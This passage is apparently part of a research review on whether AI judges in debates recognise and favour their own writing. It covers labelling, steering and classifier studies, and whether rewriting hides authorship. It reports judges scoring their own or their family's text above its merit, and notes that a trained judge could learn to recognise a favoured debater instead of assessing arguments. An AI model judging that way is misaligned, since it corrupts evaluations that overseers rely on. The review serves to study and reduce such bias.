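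GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. On XSUM, it chose correctly in both orders of the summaries for 54% of pairs, chose wrongly in both for 15%, and changed its answer when the order changed for the rest. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did little better than chance. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the two OpenAI models.

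The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and reported that 500 examples brought both above 90% accuracy. The detailed scores, which measure average confidence, support this better for GPT-3.5. When the training and test articles came from the same dataset, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 on XSUM and from 0.48 to 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 never reached 0.8 in any run that trained it on recognition. Some of its CNN/DailyMail scores are also hard to reconcile with how often it changed its answer. If a model changes its answer when the order of the two summaries is swapped, it cannot average more than 0.75 on that pair, yet Llama 2 scored 0.80 after one run despite changing its answer on 95% of pairs.

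As GPT-3.5 got better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them rose to 0.90 on XSUM and 0.97 on CNN/DailyMail. Its preference also rose when the team trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. The recognition and preference scores of all the trained models fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other.

To check that training in general was not responsible, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The team took this as evidence that the relationship holds when the training task changes.

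The control tasks also allow a reading less favourable to the claim that recognition causes preference. After being trained to choose the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-3.5 gave its own summary a recognition score of 0.17 and a preference score of 0.19. The training had nothing to do with authorship, yet the model now tended to pick the other summary on both questions, to almost the same degree. The prompts for all these tasks were nearly identical, and each asked for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to choose by length may keep doing so whatever the question, and a model trained to choose its own text may likewise keep choosing its own text. The straight-line relationship between recognition and preference would then show that training on one question affects answers to another, which is weaker than showing that recognition causes preference.

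The untrained models raise a similar doubt. The team used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely a model's confidence that it wrote a summary tracked its preference for that summary across pairs. On XSUM the correlation was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Llama 2. Llama 2 could barely recognise its own summaries, so accurate recognition cannot explain its high correlation. It seems more likely that Llama 2 answered the recognition and preference questions in the same way.

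### Swapping the labels

A simpler experiment involved no training of the models and added a source name, either correct or swapped, after each summary. This changes what the judge is told about authorship without changing the summaries.

| Judge and dataset | Self-preference, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
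| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Swapping the labels reversed the preference of both OpenAI models on XSUM, so that each favoured the summary labelled with its own name, but it changed little on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4 started with a much stronger preference on CNN/DailyMail, but that explains only part of the difference. If the scores are read as odds, the swap cut GPT-4's odds of choosing its own summary almost sixfold on XSUM and about twofold on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4 may have relied less on the label on CNN/DailyMail because the summaries there, though shorter than a debate transcript, are longer than those in XSUM and gave it more text to judge.

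Llama 2's preference jumped when the summaries were labelled, whether or not the labels were true. Its judgments clearly depended on the change in the prompt, but not on which model was named as the author of each summary.

### What remained unproved

Panickssery and colleagues wrote that their experiments support the hypothesis that self-recognition causes self-preference, but that fully validating it would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. They tried to rule out one form of reverse causation, in which training makes a model write better summaries and the model then recognises them by their quality. Judges did not generally prefer the trained models' summaries to the originals. But a judge might still decide which summary is better and then claim to have written it.

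They also distinguish two claims. The first is that models which are better at recognising themselves have a stronger self-preference, and the second is that a judge prefers a particular text because it recognises that text. Their training experiments address only the first claim, but hiding the author relies on the second, since a rewriter changes the text and not the judge's abilities. To test the second claim, they proposed paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognised it, then measuring whether the preference had gone. Mahbub and Feng later ran experiments of this kind and also found that recognition and preference were correlated.

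GPT-4 seemed to favour its own summaries more than their quality justified, since twenty people preferred them to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. However, GPT-4's preference reversed when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for confusion, so there may have been little real favouritism for self-recognition to explain.

### Picking the best answer and calling it one's own

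In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write "security questions" whose answers would reveal whether they came from another copy of the same model. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The team discarded answers that named a model or its developer, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

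To compare tests with different numbers of answers, the team assumed that a model gives each answer a score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score for its own answer comes from the same distribution with mean *X*. With two answers, the model then finds its own with probability

accuracy = Φ(*X* ÷ √2)

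where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 60% with two answers gives an *X* of about 0.36, which corresponds to about 29% with five answers, where guessing would give 20%. *X* measures any pull towards the model's own answer. A model that recognises its style and a model that merely finds its own answer better can have the same *X*.

Davidson and colleagues asked ten models to identify their own answers, and concluded that the models were choosing the best answer whoever had written it. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time. A model that simply could not recognise itself would be right about half the time. Across the ten models, weaker and stronger ones alike tended to pick the stronger model's answer as their own. The pattern stayed broadly the same when the models were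 asked which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

Some results in the summary experiment also fit this account. GPT-4, whose summaries people liked best, was the best at recognising its own. Llama 2, whose summaries people liked least, could not tell its own from those of stronger models. All three models found human summaries the easiest to recognise as not their own, and they also liked those summaries least.

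Some models did identify their own answers to particular questions with over 90% accuracy, usually when an answer contained a conspicuous habit. When answers were limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus identified its own 62% of the time if they had no introductory remark or refusal, and 82% of the time if they had an introductory remark. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose from 67% to 88% when its answer contained a refusal. A rewriter can easily delete these cues. Both models still did better than chance without them, but that could reflect a preference for their own answers rather than recognition.

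### Newer models and the single-text test

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, covering stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts one at a time and said whether it had written each one.

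Since nine in ten texts came from other models, a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. A score below 90% does not by itself show that a model cannot recognise its own text. For example, a model that answered "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 20% of the others would have some ability to recognise its own, but its accuracy would be only 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 78%.

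The F1 score is a better guide. It combines the share of a model's own texts that it identifies with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. The imaginary model would score 0.35. Every real model scored below 0.30, so recognition was weak even after allowing for differences in how often they answered "yes". GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen hardly ever labelled a text as their own. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 labelled nearly half of all texts as its own, regardless of which model wrote them.

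The models did no better when choosing the author from a list of all ten names. They were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, four models often linked good writing with these well-known families. Davidson and colleagues had found a similar habit of treating authorship as a question about quality.

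GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the construction "not merely X but Y". The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more often than any other model in the test. A judge can therefore respond to a stylistic clue to the author without identifying the author correctly.

Bai and colleagues argue that self-recognition is not the main cause of self-preference, because models mostly lack it. They suggest that judges rely on stylistic patterns that training has made familiar. The argument is persuasive for recognition that a model can report, but a "no" may also reflect caution. GPT-5 remarked in its reasoning that it should not claim authorship without being certain, and developers may have trained commercial models to avoid such claims. For yes-or-no answers, the study also used only the harder kind of test, without the side-by-side comparison that a debate judge can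 make.

A judge might also recognise text from its own model family more easily than text from other families. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them judge the same stories. A judge's character shifted the scores it gave. Judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, and belonging to the author's family did not help them recognise the author's character. A small family preference can evidently exist without a family advantage in this kind of recognition. But identifying a character is a different task from identifying a model, so the result does not rule out recognition by style.

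### What happens when the judge is told

Labels remove the need for recognition, so they show what a judge does once it believes that a text is its own. Chae and colleagues found that all ten judges scored text higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with unlabelled judging, six judges raised their scores for text labelled as their own and lowered them for text labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for text labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for text labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

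The effect also appeared with ordinary prose. The same team had the ten models write 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a common style. On a scale from 1 to 10, a self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A uniform style therefore does not protect against a label left in the transcript. Which model had actually written a proposal made no measurable difference, but the design was unlikely to detect one because it paired each judge's own proposals with others that the same judge had already scored about equally.

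Labels that name a model have less predictable effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, true labels strengthened Claude's preference for its own blog posts but made Gemini score its own much lower. Knowing that a text is its own therefore doesn't always lead a judge to prefer it. The reputation of the model's name explains these results better.

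Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested the effect of names on four texts he had written himself, so that no judge could recognise its own style. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored each text from 0 to 10 under filenames that credited it to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, a person or nobody. On average, Gemini scored texts 0.05 points higher under its own family's name than under the names of the two rival families, while GPT scored them 0.04 points lower and Claude 0.10 points lower. Effects on single texts were much larger. Claude scored a short exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name, and a book extract 0.56 points lower. In a second experiment, with 90 texts written by models, Popov found some self-preference, as well as other label effects that varied from text to text.

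The difference between "your own" and a model's name matters for the causal argument. Chae and colleagues used "your own", which directly identifies the judge as the author. A name does this only if the judge recognises it as its own, and it may not. When Bai and colleagues asked GLM-4.5 who it was, it identified itself as Claude half the time.

### Removing names from debates between models

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debate among several models rather than debate between two sides before a judge. The models answer a question, read one another's answers and may change their own, and a majority vote settles the result. Standard prompts tell each model which answer is its own and which comes from a peer.

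The team looked at cases in which a model and its peer disagreed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the model switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. They modelled the gap between the two as

conformity − obstinacy = [(α(peer) − α(own)) + (*w*(peer) − *w*(own))] ÷ total

where α is the model's prior confidence in each answer, *w* is the weight it gives to an answer because of its label, and the total scales the result. In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of one model, so the difference in confidence should average out to zero. Deleting the labels should also make the weights equal. The amount by which the gap changes after deletion therefore measures the effect of the labels.

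On medical exam questions with labelled answers, Qwen2.5 32B switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. Labels made models defer to their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. In the other two, both involving Mistral 7B, labels made the model more likely to keep its own answer.

Deleting the labels also prevented some switches from right answers to wrong ones. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but from a wrong answer to a peer's right one only 14.9% less often. Llama 3.1 8B, however, went from deferring to its peer on the same questions to favouring its own answer by about the same amount. The formula predicts a gap of zero without labels, so something else, perhaps the order of the answers in the prompt,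 must still have made the model treat the two answers differently.

These results concern debaters, so they do not measure a judge's self-preference, but they do show that knowing who wrote a text can lead a model to favour its own text or discount it. The judges in Chae and colleagues' study gave higher scores to text labelled as their own, while most of the debaters, who were deciding whether to change an answer, gave such text less weight.

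### A "written by me" signal inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, might indicate that a text is its own even if the model can't identify it as such in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a simple linear classifier could use activations to separate a model's own news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. But a judge in a debate between two models would have to tell its own text from another model's, which is a finer distinction.

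Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, went further and changed the signal. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the lead author of the summary experiment.) As *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes their results, the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text on various tasks. The base version, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, did poorly, especially when it read one text at a time. The researchers found a direction in the chat model's activations that corresponds to having written a text. By adding or subtracting it, they could make the model claim or disclaim authorship. They could also make the model treat a particular text as its own or as someone else's by applying the direction to its representation of that text, a technique they call colouring.

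This is close to the tool that was missing for testing the original hypothesis. Steering a judge to treat one side of a debate as its own, without changing the text, would show whether the internal signal alone changes the verdict. But the steering results cover only the model's answers and beliefs about authorship, and don't show whether its judgments of quality change too.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another way for recognition to work. Models in its experiments could distinguish text they had intended to produce from text someone else had inserted into their output, apparently by checking it against their earlier internal activity. A debate judge normally has no access to the internal activity that produced an argument, even if it is the same model as one of the debaters, so it would have to rely on the text.

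### Which comes first?

The experiments leave three possible explanations for the link between recognition and preference. A judge may favour a text because it recognises the text as its own. It may favour a text for other reasons and then guess that it is the author. Or the same familiar features may lead the judge both to favour the text and to identify it as its own.

The label experiments show that the belief "this is mine" can raise a score. For that belief to explain self-preference in unlabelled text, the judge must also form it more often about its own text than about others'. The size of the effect would be roughly

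bonus through recognition = (effect of the belief) × (rate of belief for own text − rate for other text)

In Chae and colleagues' main experiment, the self-label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. If a judge given no label believed that 60% of its own texts and 20% of other texts were its own, recognition would add about 0.17 points to its average preference for its own texts. If the rates were 12% and 10%, it would add less than 0.01. The yes-or-no results suggest that many models are closer to the second case. These estimates assume that a belief the judge forms itself affects scores as much as a label in the prompt, which nobody has established.

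The best explanation for the untrained models' results is that a judge's preference drives its guess about which text it wrote. This explains why weak models claim strong models' answers, and why Llama 2's two judgments agreed when its recognition was no better than chance. It does not explain why a judge would like its own text more than the text deserves. Familiarity could explain this without the judge knowing who wrote anything. Chae and colleagues object that familiarity should have made judges favour their own unlabelled selections of story ingredients, which followed recognisable patterns, but the judges did not favour them. However, every judge in that experiment read sentences from the same fixed list, so the result is evidence against a preference for familiar content but only weak evidence about familiar wording. One possible measure of familiarity is the likelihood that a judge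 assigns to a text.

What a rewriter has to change depends on which explanation is right. If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, the rewriter only has to stop them recognising it. Deleting an opening phrase or a typical refusal might be enough, and testing whether the judge still recognises its own text would show whether the rewriting had worked.

If a judge guesses that it wrote whichever argument it prefers, that test would be misleading. A rewriter could make one side's argument worse, and the judge would then stop identifying it as its own. Recognition would fall without the judge becoming any fairer. Rewriting would help only by removing features that the judge overvalues. The organisers would need to check the arguments' quality and the judge's accuracy directly.

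If judges favour their own text because it is familiar, the rewriter has to change many features of the text, including ones that no judge could name. A judge might fail every recognition test and still score its own side too generously. Making both sides equally familiar to the judge would matter more than making the new style unfamiliar, since familiarity would then raise both scores equally.

The paraphrasing test proposed by Panickssery and colleagues cannot fully separate these cases, because paraphrasing can change recognition, familiarity and quality at once, and any of these changes could explain a fall in self-preference. Labels and colouring change only the judge's belief about the author, so combining either with paraphrasing would be more informative. If a judge's preference disappears when its text is paraphrased and returns when a label restores the belief that the text is its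 own, belief is enough to produce the preference. To show that this belief also caused the preference for the original text, an experiment would have to remove the belief without paraphrasing the text and see the preference fall.

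## How much of an author's identity survives rewriting?

Training a classifier on labelled texts to tell authors apart is a stricter test of rewriting than asking the judge who wrote an argument. If a well-trained classifier cannot identify the author of a rewritten text, a judge is unlikely to. In most experiments so far, classifiers can still identify the author after rewriting.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

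The classifier had more trouble separating models from the same family. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could tell the 14B model from the 72B model in 85.5% of cases, but from the 32B model in only 63.1%. A classifier can therefore identify an author's family without reliably identifying the exact model.

Shared training text can also make models from different developers sound alike. When Sun and colleagues trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. So a rewriter or debater from another company may write like the judge if it was trained on the judge's output. Some differences probably remain even then, since the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that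 models trained on identical data can still behave in distinguishable ways.

Asking models to write in the same format does little to hide which one wrote a text. In a test with four smaller models, limiting the text to one paragraph and 100 words lowered the accuracy of identifying the author from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

### Which parts of a text give its author away

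To find out which features of an answer identify its author, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase, translate and summarise the answers.

| What the classifier read | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
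| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify most authors, since accuracy stayed near 89% after the words were shuffled. Some of the telltale words are conspicuous, such as "certainly", which GPT-4o often opens with. Others are too ordinary for a reader to notice. For example, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models did.

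Formatting is also evidence of which model wrote a text. GPT-4o tended to bold the key point of each list item, while Claude tended to use plain lists.

The high accuracy after translation is more surprising, because a Chinese version contains almost none of the original words. Sun and colleagues conclude that an answer's meaning also helps identify its author. That is probably true, but the results for paraphrases and translations overstate how much meaning contributes, because the prompts did not ask GPT-4o mini to change the formatting, and formatting alone gives 73.1% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower on the one-paragraph summaries, which remove the layout, but it was still almost three times chance.

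A paraphrase can leave much of the original wording intact. GPT-4o answered a question about coping with loneliness with a numbered list of eleven tips, the second of which begins "Volunteer: Helping others can provide a sense of purpose and community." The paraphrase changed this to "Volunteer Your Time: Helping others can give you a sense of purpose and community."

| Cue in the original answer | After paraphrase | After summary |
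|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Partly gone | Mostly gone |
| Numbered list with bold headings | Stays | Gone |
| Closing advice that begins with "Remember" | Stays | Gone |
| Choice of eleven tips | Stays | Stays |
| Order of the tips | Stays | Stays |

Claude answered the same question with seven headings, each followed by three to five short bullet points. Faithful paraphrases of the two answers would still look quite different. Even the one-paragraph summary of GPT-4o's answer mentions all eleven tips in their original order.

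Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, came closer to isolating content. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to describe the same pictures, then reduced each description to keywords. A classifier identified which model had written the description from the keywords 92.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Vocabulary still played some part, because the keywords came from the models' own descriptions. When two Qwen2.5 models paraphrased the full descriptions, accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 97.9%. Qwen is from a different family than the three models that wrote the descriptions, whereas GPT-4o mini, the rewriter in Sun and colleagues' study, is a close relative of GPT-4o. An author's identity can therefore survive rewriting even when the rewriter is unrelated to the author.

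### Heavier rewriting and newer models

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini rewrote each answer, with instructions to change the wording and sentence structure throughout but keep every claim, number and qualification. A program then cut up to 15 words from each end and removed all formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

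The classifier identified the correct model for 81.4% of the original answers, 71.9% after the paraphrase and 55.9% after both steps. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These figures are lower than Sun and colleagues' partly because the classifier was simpler, had more models to choose from and was trained on only about 640 answers per model.

A debate rewriter might hide more of an author's identity than this paraphrasing did, because uniform rewriting would give both sides the same tone and layout. Under the paraphrasing prompt, GPT-4o mini had to preserve each answer's tone, formality and broad organisation.

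Rewriting came closer to hiding which model within a family wrote a text. Accuracy at telling Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B fell from 62% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. After rewriting, a judge would have little basis for favouring its own text over that of another model in its family, but it could still favour its family's text over other families'.

The subject of a debate also affects how easily the debaters can be identified. On unaltered texts, the classifier identified the author of 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 39.4% of texts that combined four supplied notes. A supplied source leaves a model fewer choices about what to include. Debaters would therefore be easier to identify when they argue about an open question, like the one about the village pump, than when they argue about a short story that both sides have to quote.

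A debate judge also has an advantage over a classifier that reads one text at a time, because it sees two answers to the same question. Modarres and colleagues measured the value of such comparisons using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and, to some extent, its style. From each embedding *e* they subtracted *ē*, the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt:

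*e*′ = *e* − *ē*

Subtracting what the answers share, mainly their topic, leaves what is specific to each model. This raised the accuracy of the embeddings from 41.9% to 59.4% on the most heavily altered texts. A judge sees only one other answer, so it would probably gain less.

### Does the rewriter's style replace the author's?

The Ship of Theseus is a philosophical puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks are replaced one at a time. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a text keeps its author's identity when a model replaces its wording. They took texts by people and six language models, trained classifiers on half of them, and paraphrased the other half.

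After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts once, the best authorship classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.33, and the classifier labelled most of the paraphrased texts as ChatGPT's. When the researchers counted ChatGPT as the correct author of everything it had paraphrased, the score fell by only about 7%. Paraphrasing had changed the style of the texts a great deal and their content much less.

This seems to contradict the 91.4% that Sun and colleagues found after paraphrasing, but the gap probably comes mainly from how the classifiers were trained. Tripto and colleagues trained theirs only on original texts, so the classifiers relied on habits that ChatGPT had since masked with its own. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on paraphrases, so it could learn which differences remained. The two studies also used different models and kinds of text, which may explain part of the gap.

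A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose that a rewriter replaces a fraction *k* of the author's style with its own:

rewritten text = (1 − *k*) × author's style + *k* × rewriter's style + author's content

If *k* is 0.8, the rewriter's style dominates, and a classifier trained only on the originals will attribute the text to the rewriter. But the rewriter adds the same amount of its style to both sides of a debate, so this cancels out when the two are compared. A fifth of the difference in style remains, and so does all of the difference in content. A judge whose favouritism depended only on style would then give its own side about a fifth of the original bonus.

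This model also depends on the rewriter changing both texts to the same degree, which may not happen if the rewriter is from the same model family as one of the debaters. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, found that classifiers still attributed 75% to 88% of a Gemma model's summaries to Gemma after the same model rewrote them with ordinary prompts.

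### Rewriting more than once

In Tripto and colleagues' study, further paraphrases by ChatGPT did little to remove the traces of the author that remained after the first. The F1 score fell from 0.33 to 0.31 and then 0.29.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. They had models paraphrase the same sentences fifteen times in a row, and found that the wording soon began to alternate between two similar forms. In one example, the phrase "in this way" became "in this manner" and then changed back. To measure the repetition, they compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

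τ = 1 − average share of characters that differ

GPT-4o had a τ of 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B had 0.86, where 1 means perfect repetition. Switching between four different models from round to round did not stop the repetition. Each text also settled into paraphrases of itself, so two arguments with different content probably would not converge.

Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, came much closer to erasing the author's identity by changing the kind of rewriting at each step. They took research ideas from 846 computer science papers and had OpenAI and Anthropic models propose ideas for the same problems. In a setup close to uniform rewriting, the same model then summarised each human idea and its machine-written counterpart, and rewrote both in four more stages, alternating between general paraphrases, brief summaries, technical explanations and plain-language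 versions for non-experts.

The researchers trained new classifiers at every stage to tell human ideas from machine ideas. F1 scores fell from 81–92% after the first summary to 50–63% after the fifth stage. Guessing would give about 50%. The plain-language versions were the hardest to classify, with scores about 3 points below average.

Such heavy rewriting would be harmful in a debate. The prompts called for only the main idea, without results or discussion of earlier work. In the pump debate, similar prompts might keep each side's recommendation but drop the evidence about power cuts that the judge needs. Distinguishing a person's idea from a model's is also a different task from telling two models apart.

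### Methods for hiding human authors

Researchers who protect the privacy of human writers have faced the same trade-off for longer. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) recounts that early programs swapped words for synonyms and often damaged the grammar and meaning. Translating a text into another language and back changed the style more effectively but could also change the meaning. Later systems adjusted broad qualities such as formality, which may leave a writer's individual habits in place.

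In *I Am No One* (2026), a language model reads five samples of a person's writing and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. Debate organisers could prepare a similar profile of each debater and tell the rewriter which writing habits to remove.

*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a more radical method, in which a model writes a new post from a bulleted summary of the original, a template and examples of the desired style. In a debate, using the same template for every argument could remove the layout and order that survived paraphrasing in the loneliness answer. The author's choice of points would remain, and a careless summary could drop the qualifications that make a claim accurate.

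### An identifiable author is not always a recognised one

An author is identifiable if some method can work out who wrote the text, and recognised if a particular judge does so. The classifier experiments show only that authors are identifiable. The language models in Bai and colleagues' study mostly failed to recognise authors even in unaltered text.

There is nevertheless a useful link between what a classifier can find and how biased a judge can be. Suppose that two debaters argue equally well and the organisers assign them to sides A and B at random. Each of the judge's votes then doubles as a guess about which side its own family wrote. A judge that chooses its family's side in 60% of these debates is in effect a classifier with 60% accuracy, whether or not it considers authorship. Its bias therefore has a limit:

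bias ≤ accuracy of the best possible classifier − 50%

If the best possible classifier could identify the family's side in only 53% of rewritten debates, the bias could not exceed 3 percentage points. At 90%, the limit would be 40 points, far above the family preference of about 5 points in *Who Judges Matters*. A rewriter would have to hide nearly all the evidence of authorship for this limit to guarantee a fair judge. But a judge may ignore most of the evidence a classifier uses, so much lighter rewriting might be enough in practice.

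A classifier only estimates how much of an author's identity survives rewriting, since a better one may detect more. In Sun and colleagues' study, an older type of classifier reached 91.1% accuracy on the original answers, while the best reached 97.1%. If one classifier can't tell which model wrote a rewritten debate, another may still be able to.

Observers can also learn to recognize a model's writing from few examples. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on 10 examples identified which of four models had written a text 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In Tao and colleagues' study, people who had looked at 50 examples identified which of three models had written a picture description 78.4% of the time. Both tests used unaltered text, and rewriting would presumably slow the learning.

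An ordinary judge isn't trained to recognize authors, but a judge trained on many debates might learn to. If one debater usually wins in the training data, the judge can improve its score by recognizing that debater's writing habits instead of assessing the arguments. Rewriting the training debates would not prevent this if the judge could learn to recognize the debater from the traces that remain.

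Weak traces also add up when an observer knows that several texts have the same author. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) addresses this problem for people who write many posts from one account. Suppose an observer choosing between two possible authors is right 60% of the time on a single rewritten text. If the observer's errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 texts by the same author will be right 85% of the time, and a vote over 101 texts 98% of the time. Reassigning the labels A and B in each debate makes this pooling harder, because the judge cannot easily tell which texts have the same author.

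Fresh labels give no protection within a single long debate. On the most heavily altered texts in Modarres and colleagues' study, accuracy at identifying the author was 22% to 27% for 50-word extracts and about 50% for full answers. Extracts from the end of an answer were the easiest to attribute, even though the program had already removed the closing words.

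## What happens to self-preference when the text is rewritten?

Researchers have to compare a judge's verdicts on the same texts before and after rewriting to find out whether rewriting makes the judge fairer despite the traces it leaves. Mahbub and Feng altered only one of the two texts, and harmful self-preference fell or rose depending on which one they altered. Chen and colleagues had a separate model rewrite both texts in one style, which is much closer to the proposal for debates, and self-preference scores fell by 30% to 61%. Both teams tested answers to questions rather than debates.

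### Two words in the judge's own answer

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average about 4,200 words. Each model read a passage, chose one of four options and wrote a short reason. A judge read the passage, the question and two of these answers, one of them its own, and chose the one it judged correct. The team kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

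The five main judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger judges tended to overrate their own answers, while weaker judges underrated theirs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave the better answer in 66% of its pairs but chose its own answer in 73%.

Most of the analysis concerns the harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer is the wrong one. A judge's accuracy is the share of these cases in which it chooses the competitor's answer. In a separate prompt, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which answer it had written. Across 6,669 harmful cases, the correlation between claiming the wrong answer and choosing it was 0.63. If a judge picked its own answer half the time in response to each prompt, this correlation would mean its two choices matched in about 82% of cases. As in the earlier experiments, the correlation does not show which comes first.

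The idea for the alteration came from programs that detect machine-written text. Some of them change a few words and measure how far the text's likelihood falls under a given model. A large fall suggests that this model wrote the text. Mahbub and Feng reasoned that small wording changes might also disrupt self-recognition, so they had Llama 3.3 70B replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, avoiding very common words and words that appeared in the question. Llama 3.3 70B was not one of the judges, but it belongs to the same family as three of the five main judges.

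Accuracy in the harmful cases rose for the five main judges, and also for four others that the team added as a check:

| Judge | Accuracy in harmful cases, original | After two synonyms | Self-recognition, original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.78% | 33.52% | 8.28% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.84% | 32.18% | 66.99% | 65.89% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.28% | 31.43% | 76.23% | 72.94% |
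| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% | 63.94% | 46.17% | 42.84% |

### Can so small a fall in recognition explain the gain?

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms worked mainly by making judges less able to recognise their own answers. If that were the only route, the gain in accuracy would be

gain = fall in recognition × (support for own answer when recognised − support when not recognised)

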